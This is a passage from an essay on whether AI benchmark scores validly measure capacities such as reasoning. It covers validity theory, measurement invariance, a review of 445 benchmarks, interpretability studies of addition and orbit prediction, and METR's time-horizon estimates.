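Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt Kane's version to AI benchmarks. An evaluator first states the intended conclusion and the conditions that would justify it, then gathers evidence for and against each condition and narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Kane compared the steps in such an argument to the spans of a bridge, because the failure of one step can defeat the whole argument. For the developer's model, the steps would be roughly as follows.

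| Step | Conclusion about the model | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | It would do as well on new problems of the same kind | The problems are independent of the model, come independently from one population, and are numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It would do as well on other reasoning benchmarks | Success survives changes in the type and source of the problems, and results under one marking rule are a guide to results under others |
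| Conceptualisation | It would do as well at reasoning tasks in general | The problems cover the main kinds of reasoning, and the marks reflect success at them |
| Theory | It has a capacity to reason | A plausible theory explains what reasoning is and how it relates to other capacities, and the problems sample the abilities that the theory connects with it |
| Decision | A law firm should use it to check contracts | The rule for choosing a model reflects the costs and benefits, is fair to different groups and has no harmful wider effects |

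These conditions justify each step, but weaker ones are sometimes enough. For example, researchers who repeatedly adjust their models after seeing results on the same test violate the independence condition. They may still be able to estimate a model's success rate, but they will need more test items to be equally sure of it.

Extrapolation mostly requires experiments, while conceptualisation requires more argument about what the items represent. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, although about a fifth of the photographs have several plausible ones, so its scores imperfectly measure the ability to recognise what is in a picture. Schroeder and colleagues had a language model write science questions to match American school standards, and kept only those that three other models all approved. A former science teacher still found the match imperfect.

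Freiesleben and Zezulka also show how the method can narrow a conclusion from low scores. In 2017 the Fragile Families Challenge invited researchers to predict how the lives of American fifteen-year-olds had turned out, using years of surveys of 4,242 families. All 160 entries did poorly. The best score for school grades was 0.19, on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

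The poor predictions would show that lives are inherently unpredictable only if the surveys had recorded everything relevant. Other researchers interviewed 40 of the children and their families and found things the surveys had missed, such as strong support from people outside the home, which helped to explain one girl's unexpectedly good grades. Freiesleben and Zezulka accept only that predictions from the data usually available will probably be poor. Similarly, if every current model failed a reasoning benchmark, that would not show that machines cannot reason.

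The method is good at exposing a missing step, but it doesn't help much in deciding what reasoning is. An evaluator who reaches the "theory" row of the table has to find a theory elsewhere. Kane himself accepted that conclusions about theoretical constructs usually need the kind of network Cronbach and Meehl described.

### A property that causes the scores

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) proposed a much simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring a property if the property exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A mercury thermometer is valid for measuring temperature because temperature exists and makes the mercury expand. Borsboom and colleagues therefore wanted researchers to study how a property affects test scores instead of how it relates to other properties.

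This definition separates whether a test works from whether anyone has good reason to think so. In *The end of construct validity* (2009), Borsboom and other colleagues argue that accounts like Kane's conflate the two. Early chemists believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, and they had evidence that some of their measurements measured it. If validity is the strength of the evidence for an interpretation, their interpretation was valid until other chemists refuted the theory. Borsboom's group found this absurd, because phlogiston never existed. A follower of Kane could reply that the chemists were justified but wrong, which seems a fair description. But anyone assessing a developer's claim that a model can reason wants to know whether the claim is true, as well as whether the developer was justified in making it.

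Under the causal definition, one test can also measure different things in different groups. Suppose three systems answer by recall and have stored the answers to 50, 70 and 90 of the 100 published multiplication problems. They score 50, 70 and 90, and the differences come entirely from how many answers each has stored, so that is what the test measures in this group. In a group of systems that all do long multiplication but slip at different rates, the same test would measure how reliably they calculate. If every system got every problem right, the scores could not establish validity in this sense, even if all the systems were calculating, because there would be no differences to explain.

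Showing that a psychological property exists can take decades. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of working memory, which people use to hold and manipulate information. In 1974, psychologists proposed, mainly on theoretical grounds, that it differs from short-term memory. Experiments over the next quarter of a century gradually supported the view that the two are connected but distinct. AI researchers have some advantages, because they can change a model's training data or instructions and see what happens to its scores, and they can retest a model without giving it any record of the previous test.

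Both parts of the definition are hard for the developer to satisfy. Freiesleben finds it unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an internal property, beyond behaving in the ways we associate with reasoning. Researchers who study the insides of models have mostly explained much narrower behaviour, such as adding numbers. If the developer instead defines reasoning as the behaviour itself, reasoning can no longer be the cause of that behaviour.

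### The case for networks in AI

Freiesleben concludes that Cronbach and Meehl's account suits AI models best. Under this account, researchers must work out what they mean by "reasoning" before they write a benchmark, but they don't have to find reasoning inside the model first. The account may also work better for models than for people. Psychologists' networks are often sparse because they cannot keep the same people in a laboratory for hundreds of tests, but giving a model another benchmark is relatively easy.

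Borsboom has objected that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". For example, the size of a model's file does not measure reasoning, but it might have many of the correlations that a network predicts, because larger models tend to do better on both reasoning and memory benchmarks. On Borsboom's account, file size fails as a measure of reasoning because better reasoning does not make the file larger.

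Freiesleben agrees that correlations do not establish a cause. But if a real capacity produces the scores, it should also produce regular correlations, so their absence would count against the claim that the capacity exists. Even if there is no such capacity, the correlations give us some reason to describe models with words from human psychology, because those words will help us predict what the models do.

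I think this reply succeeds, but it limits what the claim can explain. If "the model can reason" means only that its scores fit the pattern we expect of a reasoner, the claim describes a broad behavioural disposition. That may be all a user needs to know, but it does not give the developer a capacity that explains the 90 per cent score. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* goes further and recommends replacing nomological networks with theories that researchers judge by how well they explain.

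Existing benchmarks would have trouble meeting even the network standard. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings, and grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured. Rankings from different reasoning benchmarks agreed with each other about as well as they agreed with rankings from knowledge benchmarks.

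The result was similar for individual questions. Desai and colleagues predicted models' answers to questions they had set aside, using either one ability estimate per model for a pair of benchmarks or a separate estimate for each benchmark. They scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. For pairs of a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark, separate estimates improved the score by only 0.011, less than the 0.016 for pairs in which both benchmarks were supposed to measure reasoning. The improvement was larger, 0.062, for pairs of a test of refusing harmful requests and a test of refusing harmless ones.

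Desai and colleagues' finding means that a high score on a typical reasoning benchmark, even with a matching score on a second one, is weak evidence of reasoning as distinct from knowledge. They found much the same pattern in models from before and after October 2024. Reasoning and knowledge could still be different things in a language model, since training may improve both. The researchers did not adjust for the tendency of some models to do better at everything, and they suggest doing so in future.

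How a benchmark collects and marks answers also mattered. In one analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, sharing a format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a subject did. When the researchers classified formats only by whether a language model marked the answers, sharing a subject no longer predicted greater agreement.

One popular test of social bias, BBQ, may partly measure reasoning. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. But companies often report no other bias test when they release a model.

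### Should models take human tests?

Sühr and colleagues think researchers should stop treating tests designed for people as measurements of AI. They point out that a heart-rate monitor reading zero on a robot arm does not show that the robot is dead. Psychologists choose and check test items using a particular human population. The items may work differently in a language model, and the construct itself may not apply to it.

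Psychologists have a standard way of investigating this. They model the answer to each item as:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢ × ξ + εᵢ

- Xᵢ is the answer to item i, as a number.
- ξ is the test-taker's true level of the construct.
- λᵢ is the item's loading, or how strongly the answer depends on that level.
- αᵢ is the average answer when ξ is zero.
- εᵢ is everything else that affects the answer.

Two groups' scores are comparable only if people with the same true level of the construct tend to give the same answers whichever group they belong to. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. If an item's loading, λᵢ, is large in one group and near zero in the other, the item is evidence about the construct only in the first group.

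Sühr and colleagues tested this with a personality questionnaire. One item asks whether the test-taker is inventive and finds clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, the item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, meaning that open-mindedness explained about 36 per cent of the variation in their answers. When GPT-4 took the questionnaire 100 times, the loading was 0.25, and open-mindedness explained about 6 per cent.

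The comparison is not quite fair, because the human figure measures how 470 people differ from one another, while the other measures random variation in a single model's answers. If one person took the questionnaire 100 times, we would not expect her answers to vary as different people's do. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating a model as a population is disputable, but add that other methods, such as telling the model to answer as various characters, did not produce measurement invariance either.

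Their warning about average scores is more convincing. Personality questionnaires usually include some statements that count towards a trait and some that count against it. Suppose a model answers 4 out of 5 to everything. The scorer reverses the 4 to a 2 on statements that count against the trait. If there are equal numbers of each kind, the model averages 3, which is close to the human average on most traits. Its scores look like those of a person with a moderate personality, although its answers did not depend on the content of the statements. A model could get this result by accident so easily that it is hardly a test of the claim about its personality.

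A bar exam is a useful check on human lawyers partly because a person who knows enough law to pass is unlikely to invent court cases. We cannot assume the same of a language model that passes. A judge in Wyoming punished three lawyers for citing cases that AI had made up.

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to develop constructs specifically for AI, based on how models actually differ. Freiesleben would still begin with human theory, because readers bring their expectations of people to the word "reasoning". Readers would probably keep understanding the word in its old sense even if researchers gave it a new technical meaning.

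Freiesleben chooses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which organises human abilities into three levels. The bottom level consists of narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence or completing a logical argument. Several of these tasks make up reasoning, which is in the middle level alongside abilities such as working memory and processing speed. The top level is a general factor that accounts for the correlations between these abilities. A researcher would write a benchmark for each reasoning task, combine the results into a reasoning score, and check whether that score relates to the other abilities as the theory predicts.

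Freiesleben's view is less opposed to Sühr and colleagues' than it sounds. Freiesleben borrows the theory but does not assume that the existing test questions will work, since models may have seen many of them in training. Sühr and colleagues say that anyone who credits a machine with "intelligence" must show that its scores follow the pattern we would expect from the human concept.

They disagree more about what to do if the human pattern fails to appear. Some studies suggest that language models do very well at reasoning but badly at working memory, which does not fit the theory. Freiesleben would suspect the benchmarks first, because AI researchers have little experience validating them. Revising the benchmarks once or twice for that reason is reasonable, but researchers who kept revising them until the human pattern emerged would be repeating what the early testers did when they kept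 the items whose results matched teachers' judgments. Freiesleben accepts that the theory may eventually have to change for AI.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Most people who publish benchmarks provide only part of this evidence. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviews 445 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024, each of which introduced a new language-model benchmark or substantially changed an old one. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 articles to 2,189, a language model cut these to 522, and 29 experts read the remainder and selected the 445.

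| What the articles did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark was supposed to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared it with other benchmarks for similar things | 35.2% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |

Of the definitions given, 47.8 per cent were of concepts whose meaning researchers dispute, so only about 41 per cent of all the articles gave a widely agreed definition. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

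Researchers often chose items for convenience. In 12.3 per cent of cases, they used only readily available material, and in another 27.0 per cent they used it in part. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger with the AIME, an American mathematics contest. Contestants may not use calculators, so the problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on them would be a poor guide to its performance with larger numbers.

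These percentages depend on some difficult judgements. When a second reviewer assessed a random sample of 46 articles, agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing them at these conferences. An article that offers no evidence of validity may still describe a good benchmark, but readers can't tell that from the article.

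### Checking a published claim

Suppose a journalist reports that a model solved 95 per cent of the problems in GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, and concludes that the model is good at logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues assess GSM8K as a worked example and answer some of the questions a reader should ask about such a claim.

1. How far does the claim go beyond the score? Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for measuring performance on school mathematics. They want a clearer explanation before anyone moves from mathematics problems to logical reasoning.
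2. Do the items cover what the claim covers? GSM8K's makers gave their writers varied prompts, which helps within school mathematics. But the collection contains no legal arguments or plans, so it can't show how a model would handle them.
3. What else could raise or lower the score? The problems require reading comprehension and calculation as well as reasoning. GSM8K's makers let their own model use a calculator, and a model without one might lose marks for its arithmetic. Contamination has probably raised some scores.
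4. What do the scores correlate with, and what are they unrelated to? Agreement with another reasoning benchmark means little if the scores agree equally well with tests of knowledge. The best evidence is a prediction that would probably have failed if the claim were false.
5. If the test was designed for people, has anyone shown that it works in the same way for models? Someone who compares a model's result with a human average needs this evidence. Someone who only wants to know how many problems the model can solve does not.
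6. Did whatever raised the score improve anything else? Cronbach and Meehl cite a useful rule about coaching. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the test score, the test can still be a valid measure of intellectual ability, but if it improves only the score, the test is a poor one. The developer could likewise train a model on word problems and see whether it gets better at other kinds of reasoning.
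7. Is the difference between two models larger than chance would produce? GSM8K's makers compared their models over several runs and reported how much the results varied.
8. Does somebody want to act on the score? A school choosing a mathematics tutor would also need to know whether the model can explain a mistake to a child, which GSM8K does not test.

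## Can looking inside a model settle what its scores cannot?

Researchers who have a language model's parameters can record every number it computes on the way to an answer, change some of those numbers and run it again, which psychologists cannot do with a child. Yet AI researchers have mostly judged models by their output. *Beyond Behavior* (Konigsberg, 2026) traces this habit to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether their output could pass for a thinking being's.

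Unlike behavioural tests, internal evidence seems to offer a way to find a cause of a model's right answers that researchers can describe without mentioning the score. Chemists could identify morphine without watching anyone fall asleep, so "the morphine did it" explained more than "the sleep-inducing power did it". Finding such a cause in a model might also satisfy Borsboom's requirement that a real property cause the differences in scores.

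### Reading and altering a model's activity

Nearly all language models are transformers, a type of neural network that represents each token of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list layer by layer. GPT-J, a model from 2021, has 28 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token.

To find out what the activations encode, researchers often train a small separate program, called a probe, to recover some fact from the activations alone. After a model has read "The keys to the cabinet", for example, a probe might recover that the subject is plural. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. In the multiplication example, even the recalling system has to register the digits of 347 and 286 to look up the answer. A powerful enough probe could work out from those digits that 347 × 6 is 2,082, but then the probe would be doing the multiplication.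 Researchers therefore prefer very simple probes.

To find out whether a model uses the information in its activations, researchers have to change that information. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which erasing information about singular and plural from a model's activations made it worse at matching verbs to their subjects. Van Duijn and colleagues regard interventions like this as the strongest evidence for claims about machine cognition, but note that they are scarce.

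Intervening inside two systems can tell them apart even if they always give the same answers. Suppose one system calculates the products of three-digit numbers and another looks them up in a complete table. No three-digit multiplication question could distinguish them. The calculating system finds 347 × 286 by adding 2,082, 27,760 and 69,400 to get 99,242. If an engineer changes 2,082 to 2,083 partway through, the answer should become 99,243. The lookup system has no such intermediate step to change.

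### How three language models add

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama3.1-8B 98.0 per cent. GPT-J could have got its score by storing the answers to 8,050 sums or by using a general method of addition that sometimes goes wrong.

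They began by recording GPT-J's activations for every number from 0 to 360. Parts of the activations repeated every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, and for numbers below 100 another part rose roughly in a straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined these patterns, along with a cycle of 100, into what they call a generalised helix. A person climbing a spiral staircase moves along a helix, going round in circles while gaining height. Here each number has one height and a position on four circles. Its position on a circle that repeats every T numbers is:

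(cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T))

where a is the number. The circle that repeats every 10 numbers records the last digit, and the one that repeats every 2 records whether the number is odd or even.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by turning these circles like the hands of a clock. The table shows how this would work for 27 + 35.

| Circle repeats every | Turn for 27 | Turn for 35 | Combined turn | What it shows about the sum |
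|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | a full turn | it is even |
| 5 | 2/5 | 0 | 2/5 | it is 2 more than a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 7/10 | 5/10 | a full turn and 2/10 | it ends in 2 |
| 100 | 27/100 | 35/100 | 62/100 | it is 62 or 162 |

The circles cannot distinguish 62 from 162, but the height could.

In GPT-J, components, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices that represent the two numbers to the end of the prompt. Layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

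Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this account mainly by transplanting activations from one problem to another. For example, a researcher could record the activations for 27 in the problem 27 + 35, then substitute them for the activations for 41 in 41 + 35. If those activations carry the information the model uses, its output should shift towards 62. They first transplanted the real activations, then an approximation built from only the nine coordinates of the helix. For comparison, they used the first nine principal components, a general-purpose summary made without assuming any circular structure. The table gives GPT-J's largest shift towards the right answer.

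| Task | Real activations | Helix | General-purpose summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, ignoring the remainder | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Remainder when a is divided by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

On addition problems, the helix produced 86 per cent of the effect of the real activations. Deleting the helix from the activations harmed addition about as much as deleting everything the model had recorded about the number. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the method does not find useful helices in just any data.

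Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the computation in layers 14 to 18, where the adding happens. They suspect that these layers use the identity cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b), but a sceptic could suggest that the layers look up combinations in a table. The behaviour of individual neurons makes this unlikely. GPT-J could complete 80 per cent of the prompts with about 1 per cent of its neurons, and the inputs to these neurons rose and fell in regular waves as the numbers changed. Replacing the inputs with simple wave formulas preserved about three-quarters of the performance. There is no reason to expect such regularity from a table of unrelated sums.

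So there is good evidence that GPT-J has a general procedure for adding small numbers, and that this procedure helps cause its right answers. Anyone who denied that the recalling system had a capacity to add, on the grounds that it lacked such a procedure, should probably accept that GPT-J has a capacity to add numbers below 100.

To say that the model has a capacity for arithmetic is a much bigger claim. The helix did worse than the general-purpose summary at division, at multiplication by 1.5 and at solving the equation, which suggests that the model also uses something else for these tasks. Other models may also add differently. Gemma-2-9B reads each digit as a separate token, so it needs some further method to put the digits together. Even among the three models tested, the helix for the sum mattered less in Llama, which was the best at adding. Nikankin and colleagues had studied the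 same three models and concluded that they rely on many separate rules of thumb. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that a model may use their clock alongside other methods.

### A model that predicted orbits

A system can also predict something very accurately without the understanding we would expect behind the predictions. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses in the seventeenth century. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the masses of the sun and the planet and on the distance r between them:

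F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses and G is a constant. If the distance doubles, the force falls to a quarter. The law also applies to many things besides orbits, such as tides.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a small transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the next position in new solar systems with an average squared error about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planets had not moved. To find out whether it had learned anything like Newton's mechanics, the researchers gave it a little further training on a new task and observed how it generalised, without looking inside the model. They chose this test because a physicist who knows Newton's laws can apply them to a new problem after seeing very few examples.

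The general version of the test used 100 small sets of examples. In each set, the right answer was a simple function of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which are the quantities that matter in Newton's mechanics. If the model organised orbits by these quantities, it should have made similar predictions for orbits in similar states. But it often made different predictions for similar states and similar predictions for very different ones.

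Vafa and colleagues then trained the model to predict the force itself, and used a program that searches for a formula to fit the model's predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was:

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁))

In this formula, the force does not depend on the distance between the planet and the sun. When the researchers gave a very simple learning method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law all five times, so the examples were enough for a system that already had the right quantities.

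They also ran a smaller experiment on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet, with the size of the force at ten of them, and asked for the missing values. Most of the results were poor. But the prompt did not mention that the values were forces, so the models could have failed to recognise the problem even if they could have applied Newton's law to it. These three models are also well behind today's best.

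The result for the orbit model is stronger, but a failure to transfer can have more than one cause. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found a likely cause by examining the trained model. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. Neighbouring intervals began with unrelated random codes, so the model had to learn which ones were close together. A probe could recover the coordinates only roughly, at 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Without accurate positions, a model cannot work out accurate distances, so it cannot calculate the force.

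Liu and colleagues then trained new models that received coordinates as ordinary numbers, and varied how many past positions the models could use.

| Past positions available | How well a probe recovered the force | How well a probe recovered the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Models given a long history of positions seem to have fitted an ellipse to the whole orbit, as Kepler did, while models given only two positions seem to have calculated the force at each moment, as Newton would have. The first group predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to small errors. A benchmark of orbit prediction would therefore have ranked that group first, although the force-based method might be more useful when something disturbs the orbit.

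Liu and colleagues used only probes, which showed what the models encoded but not which quantities the models used. The contrast is also a matter of degree, since 0.9 is far from zero. But the experiment gives a plausible reason for the earlier model's failure that researchers could not have found from its predictions alone.

### The case for giving internal evidence more weight

*A Bayesian epistemology for LLM evaluation* argues that such cases should be common. Behaviour tells us less about models than about people, because we know less about models beforehand. Studying a model's internal activity shows more directly how it produces its answers, so it can distinguish between explanations that make the observed behaviour equally likely.

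Raphaël Millière and Jennifer Hu have developed a similar framework for comparing people, animals and machines. The summary of their work that Hughes (2026) circulated in *MQ Philosophy WIP* adds that researchers should run the experiment they expect to remove the most uncertainty. Suppose we know that a system either calculates three-digit products or looks them up in a complete table, and we think these equally likely. Changing a partial product would remove all the uncertainty about which it does, while another three-digit problem would remove none.

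Researchers rarely know that only two explanations are possible. Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for a clock partly because earlier researchers had found one in tiny networks trained to add. Others had then found that some of those networks used a different procedure, which they called the "pizza". Liu and colleagues point out that anyone who uses a probe has to know beforehand what to look for. Internal evidence can therefore also fit several explanations, including some nobody has thought of, although an intervention usually rules out more of them than another test question would.

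### The case for starting with behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, are much less optimistic about internal evidence. They write about beliefs, desires and intentions rather than skills, and they object to a common method of looking for these states. For example, researchers list the features of a belief, search a model's activations for something with those features, and conclude that the model has beliefs if they find it.

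Friedman and Duede's first worry is that the findings are fragile. One group trained a probe to distinguish true statements from false ones, but others showed that it failed on sentences containing "not". Later researchers found a more general pattern for truth in larger models and could make a model treat a true statement as false by altering that pattern. Another group found that two patterns were involved, only one of which applied to new kinds of statement. The early failure shows how easily a probe can pick up something narrower than its label suggests, but given the later findings, it does not show that the search for a general pattern is hopeless.

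The labels researchers choose for a probe can also change the result. Some researchers trained a model on moves from the board game Othello and tried to recover the board position from the model's activations. Simple probes worked much better at classifying pieces as "mine" or "yours" than as black or white. A probe labeled as detecting truth might instead detect what most experts believe, since true statements are usually the ones most experts believe.

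Friedman and Duede's deeper objection is that we distinguish mental states partly by how they affect behaviour in different situations. A barrister may act on the assumption that her client is innocent without believing it. The assumption is consistent, guides what she says and leads to much the same arguments in court as a belief would. To tell the assumption from a belief, we would have to see what she says to a friend, or whether she would trust the client with her savings. Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes can make such distinctions.

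Friedman and Duede find the same difficulty in research on how a Claude model writes rhyming couplets. Before the model reaches the end of a line, its internal activity already represents possible rhyming words, and a word it does not choose can still influence the line. The philosopher Williams thought this influence counted against calling the chosen word an intention, because people who intend something commit themselves to it. Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a backup plan in mind, which affects how they carry out their first plan. Both sides accept the finding about the model's internal activity but disagree about what an intention is.

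Friedman and Duede borrow a comparison from neuroscience. Some fish produce a weak electric field to find objects in the dark, and they adjust it when another fish's field interferes. Researchers had studied this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They then watched the fish hunt and learned that such signals mostly come from other fish trying to communicate, while signals from prey affect only a small part of the fish. When they applied signals to a small area instead, they discovered a filtering mechanism in the brain that they would otherwise have missed.

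Friedman and Duede want researchers to vary the conversation, its history and the tools available to a model, and see what the model does. For example, one group asked models whether governments should ban single-use plastics and then gave them a choice between disposable and reusable cutlery. After the models had debated or read about the subject, both their answers and their choices changed. This finding is useful even if the models don't believe anything. But even a very wide range of behavioural tests would not solve the problem of Block's machine, which converses sensibly by looking up every reply.

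### Do the two positions conflict?

The Bayesian argument and Friedman and Duede's argument conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they address different questions. The Bayesian argument is about which procedure produces a given performance, while Friedman and Duede ask when a procedure or an internal state deserves a psychological name. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's experiment, the model's behaviour established which task the mechanism performed, since they could call it a mechanism for addition only because it led to correct sums. The transplants then provided evidence about how it worked.

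*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) recommends this division of labour. It tests whether a model's outputs fit together as if they came from a single set of beliefs, and treats the result as a precise description of what an explanation of the model's internal workings would have to account for. It also accepts that a sceptic could agree with every prediction and still deny that the model has beliefs.

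People still disagree about which kind of research should come first, and the answer probably depends on the capacity. Everybody agrees on what counts as adding 27 and 35, so researchers can go straight to rival explanations of how a model does it, but people do not agree on what counts as reasoning. Someone who accepts Boghossian's demanding definition would look for a state in which the model takes the premises to justify the conclusion, while someone with a more permissive definition would be satisfied by a general procedure. They could not settle which definition to use by studying a complete diagram of the model. Once they had chosen one, the diagram could show that the model met the definition in some tasks and relied on memory in others.

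### How far internal accounts reach

By late 2026 researchers had good internal evidence for several narrow skills. Millière and Buckner cite recent studies by other groups that identified the parts of language models that make verbs agree with their subjects and that connect a question word with the gap it fills in a sentence. Van Duijn and colleagues find that internal evidence is strongest for "world models", such as a record of the pieces on a game board, but only in limited domains. They find it mostly absent for agents.

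Even the evidence from board games is mixed. Vafa and colleagues trained several models on Othello and found that at least 99 per cent of their top-ranked moves were legal. When they trained the models further to reconstruct the board, the models often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one. The models appear to have tracked only as much of the position as they needed to choose a legal move.

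Another obstacle is that often only the developers can look inside the most capable models, whose scores prompt the largest claims about reasoning. Vafa and colleagues could not run their full test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, partly because the companies do not release the parameters. Without the parameters, outside researchers also cannot record or alter a model's activations.

Internal experiments could still help with the dispute between Spearman and Thomson. Researchers can remove parts of a model and see which scores fall, but they can't remove Thomson's mental elements from a person one at a time. The helix looks more like one of Thomson's elements than like a general factor. It reproduced 95 per cent of the effect of the real activations in subtraction but only 66 per cent in multiplication by 1.5, so the model relies on it more for some tasks than for others.

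Suppose removing a component lowered a model's scores in mathematics, law and planning. This would be better evidence of a shared cause than a correlation between the scores, but the cause might not be a capacity to reason. Removing a component that helped the model read the questions would also lower all three scores.

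## How do today's capability evaluations fare against the objections of the 1920s?

Most critics of mental tests in the 1920s had in mind a single test that many people took once, whereas AI evaluators give a few models many tasks. Three of their current practices involve quite different kinds of claim. METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, estimates the length of tasks a model can complete. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define general intelligence by a profile of human abilities. OpenAI estimates how often AI agents complete the work its researchers give them.

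### Three ways to measure what a model can do

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced METR's measure because they thought the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. One way to write the curve is:

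p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

- p is the chance that the model completes a task.
- t is the time the task takes a person.
- h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon.
- β sets how steeply the chance falls.

A model's horizon, h, is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it has a 50 per cent chance of completing. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, h is about 17.4 hours, and the chance of success reaches 80 per cent at 3.1 hours. These figures imply that β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, is about 0.8, and that the model has a 91 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task. Models are usually several times faster than people, so the horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the model works.

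Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's figures for several models from the first half of 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50 per cent horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80 per cent horizon, so which model looks better depends on how much reliability one wants. The estimates are also rough. METR's 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50 per cent horizon runs from 5 to 61 hours.

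Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's later fit puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that figures above 16 hours are unreliable, and only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. METR therefore added much longer and more open-ended tasks for its latest update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

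Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, say that an AI system has general intelligence if it matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which Freiesleben also favours, and weight ten abilities equally: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57 per cent, with full marks for mathematics but zero for storing long-term memories. Several generations of models have appeared since, so the score now mainly illustrates the method.

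OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) concerns ordinary work instead of a test. In October, agents finished without human help an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds that the rate for four- to eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Between August and mid-October, the success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

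OpenAI's rates describe performance. METR's time horizon summarises a behavioural disposition, because it predicts how a model would do on similar tasks outside the set. Hendrycks and colleagues make the strongest claim, since "general intelligence" is supposed to be a capacity. The table shows how the objections of the 1920s apply to each.

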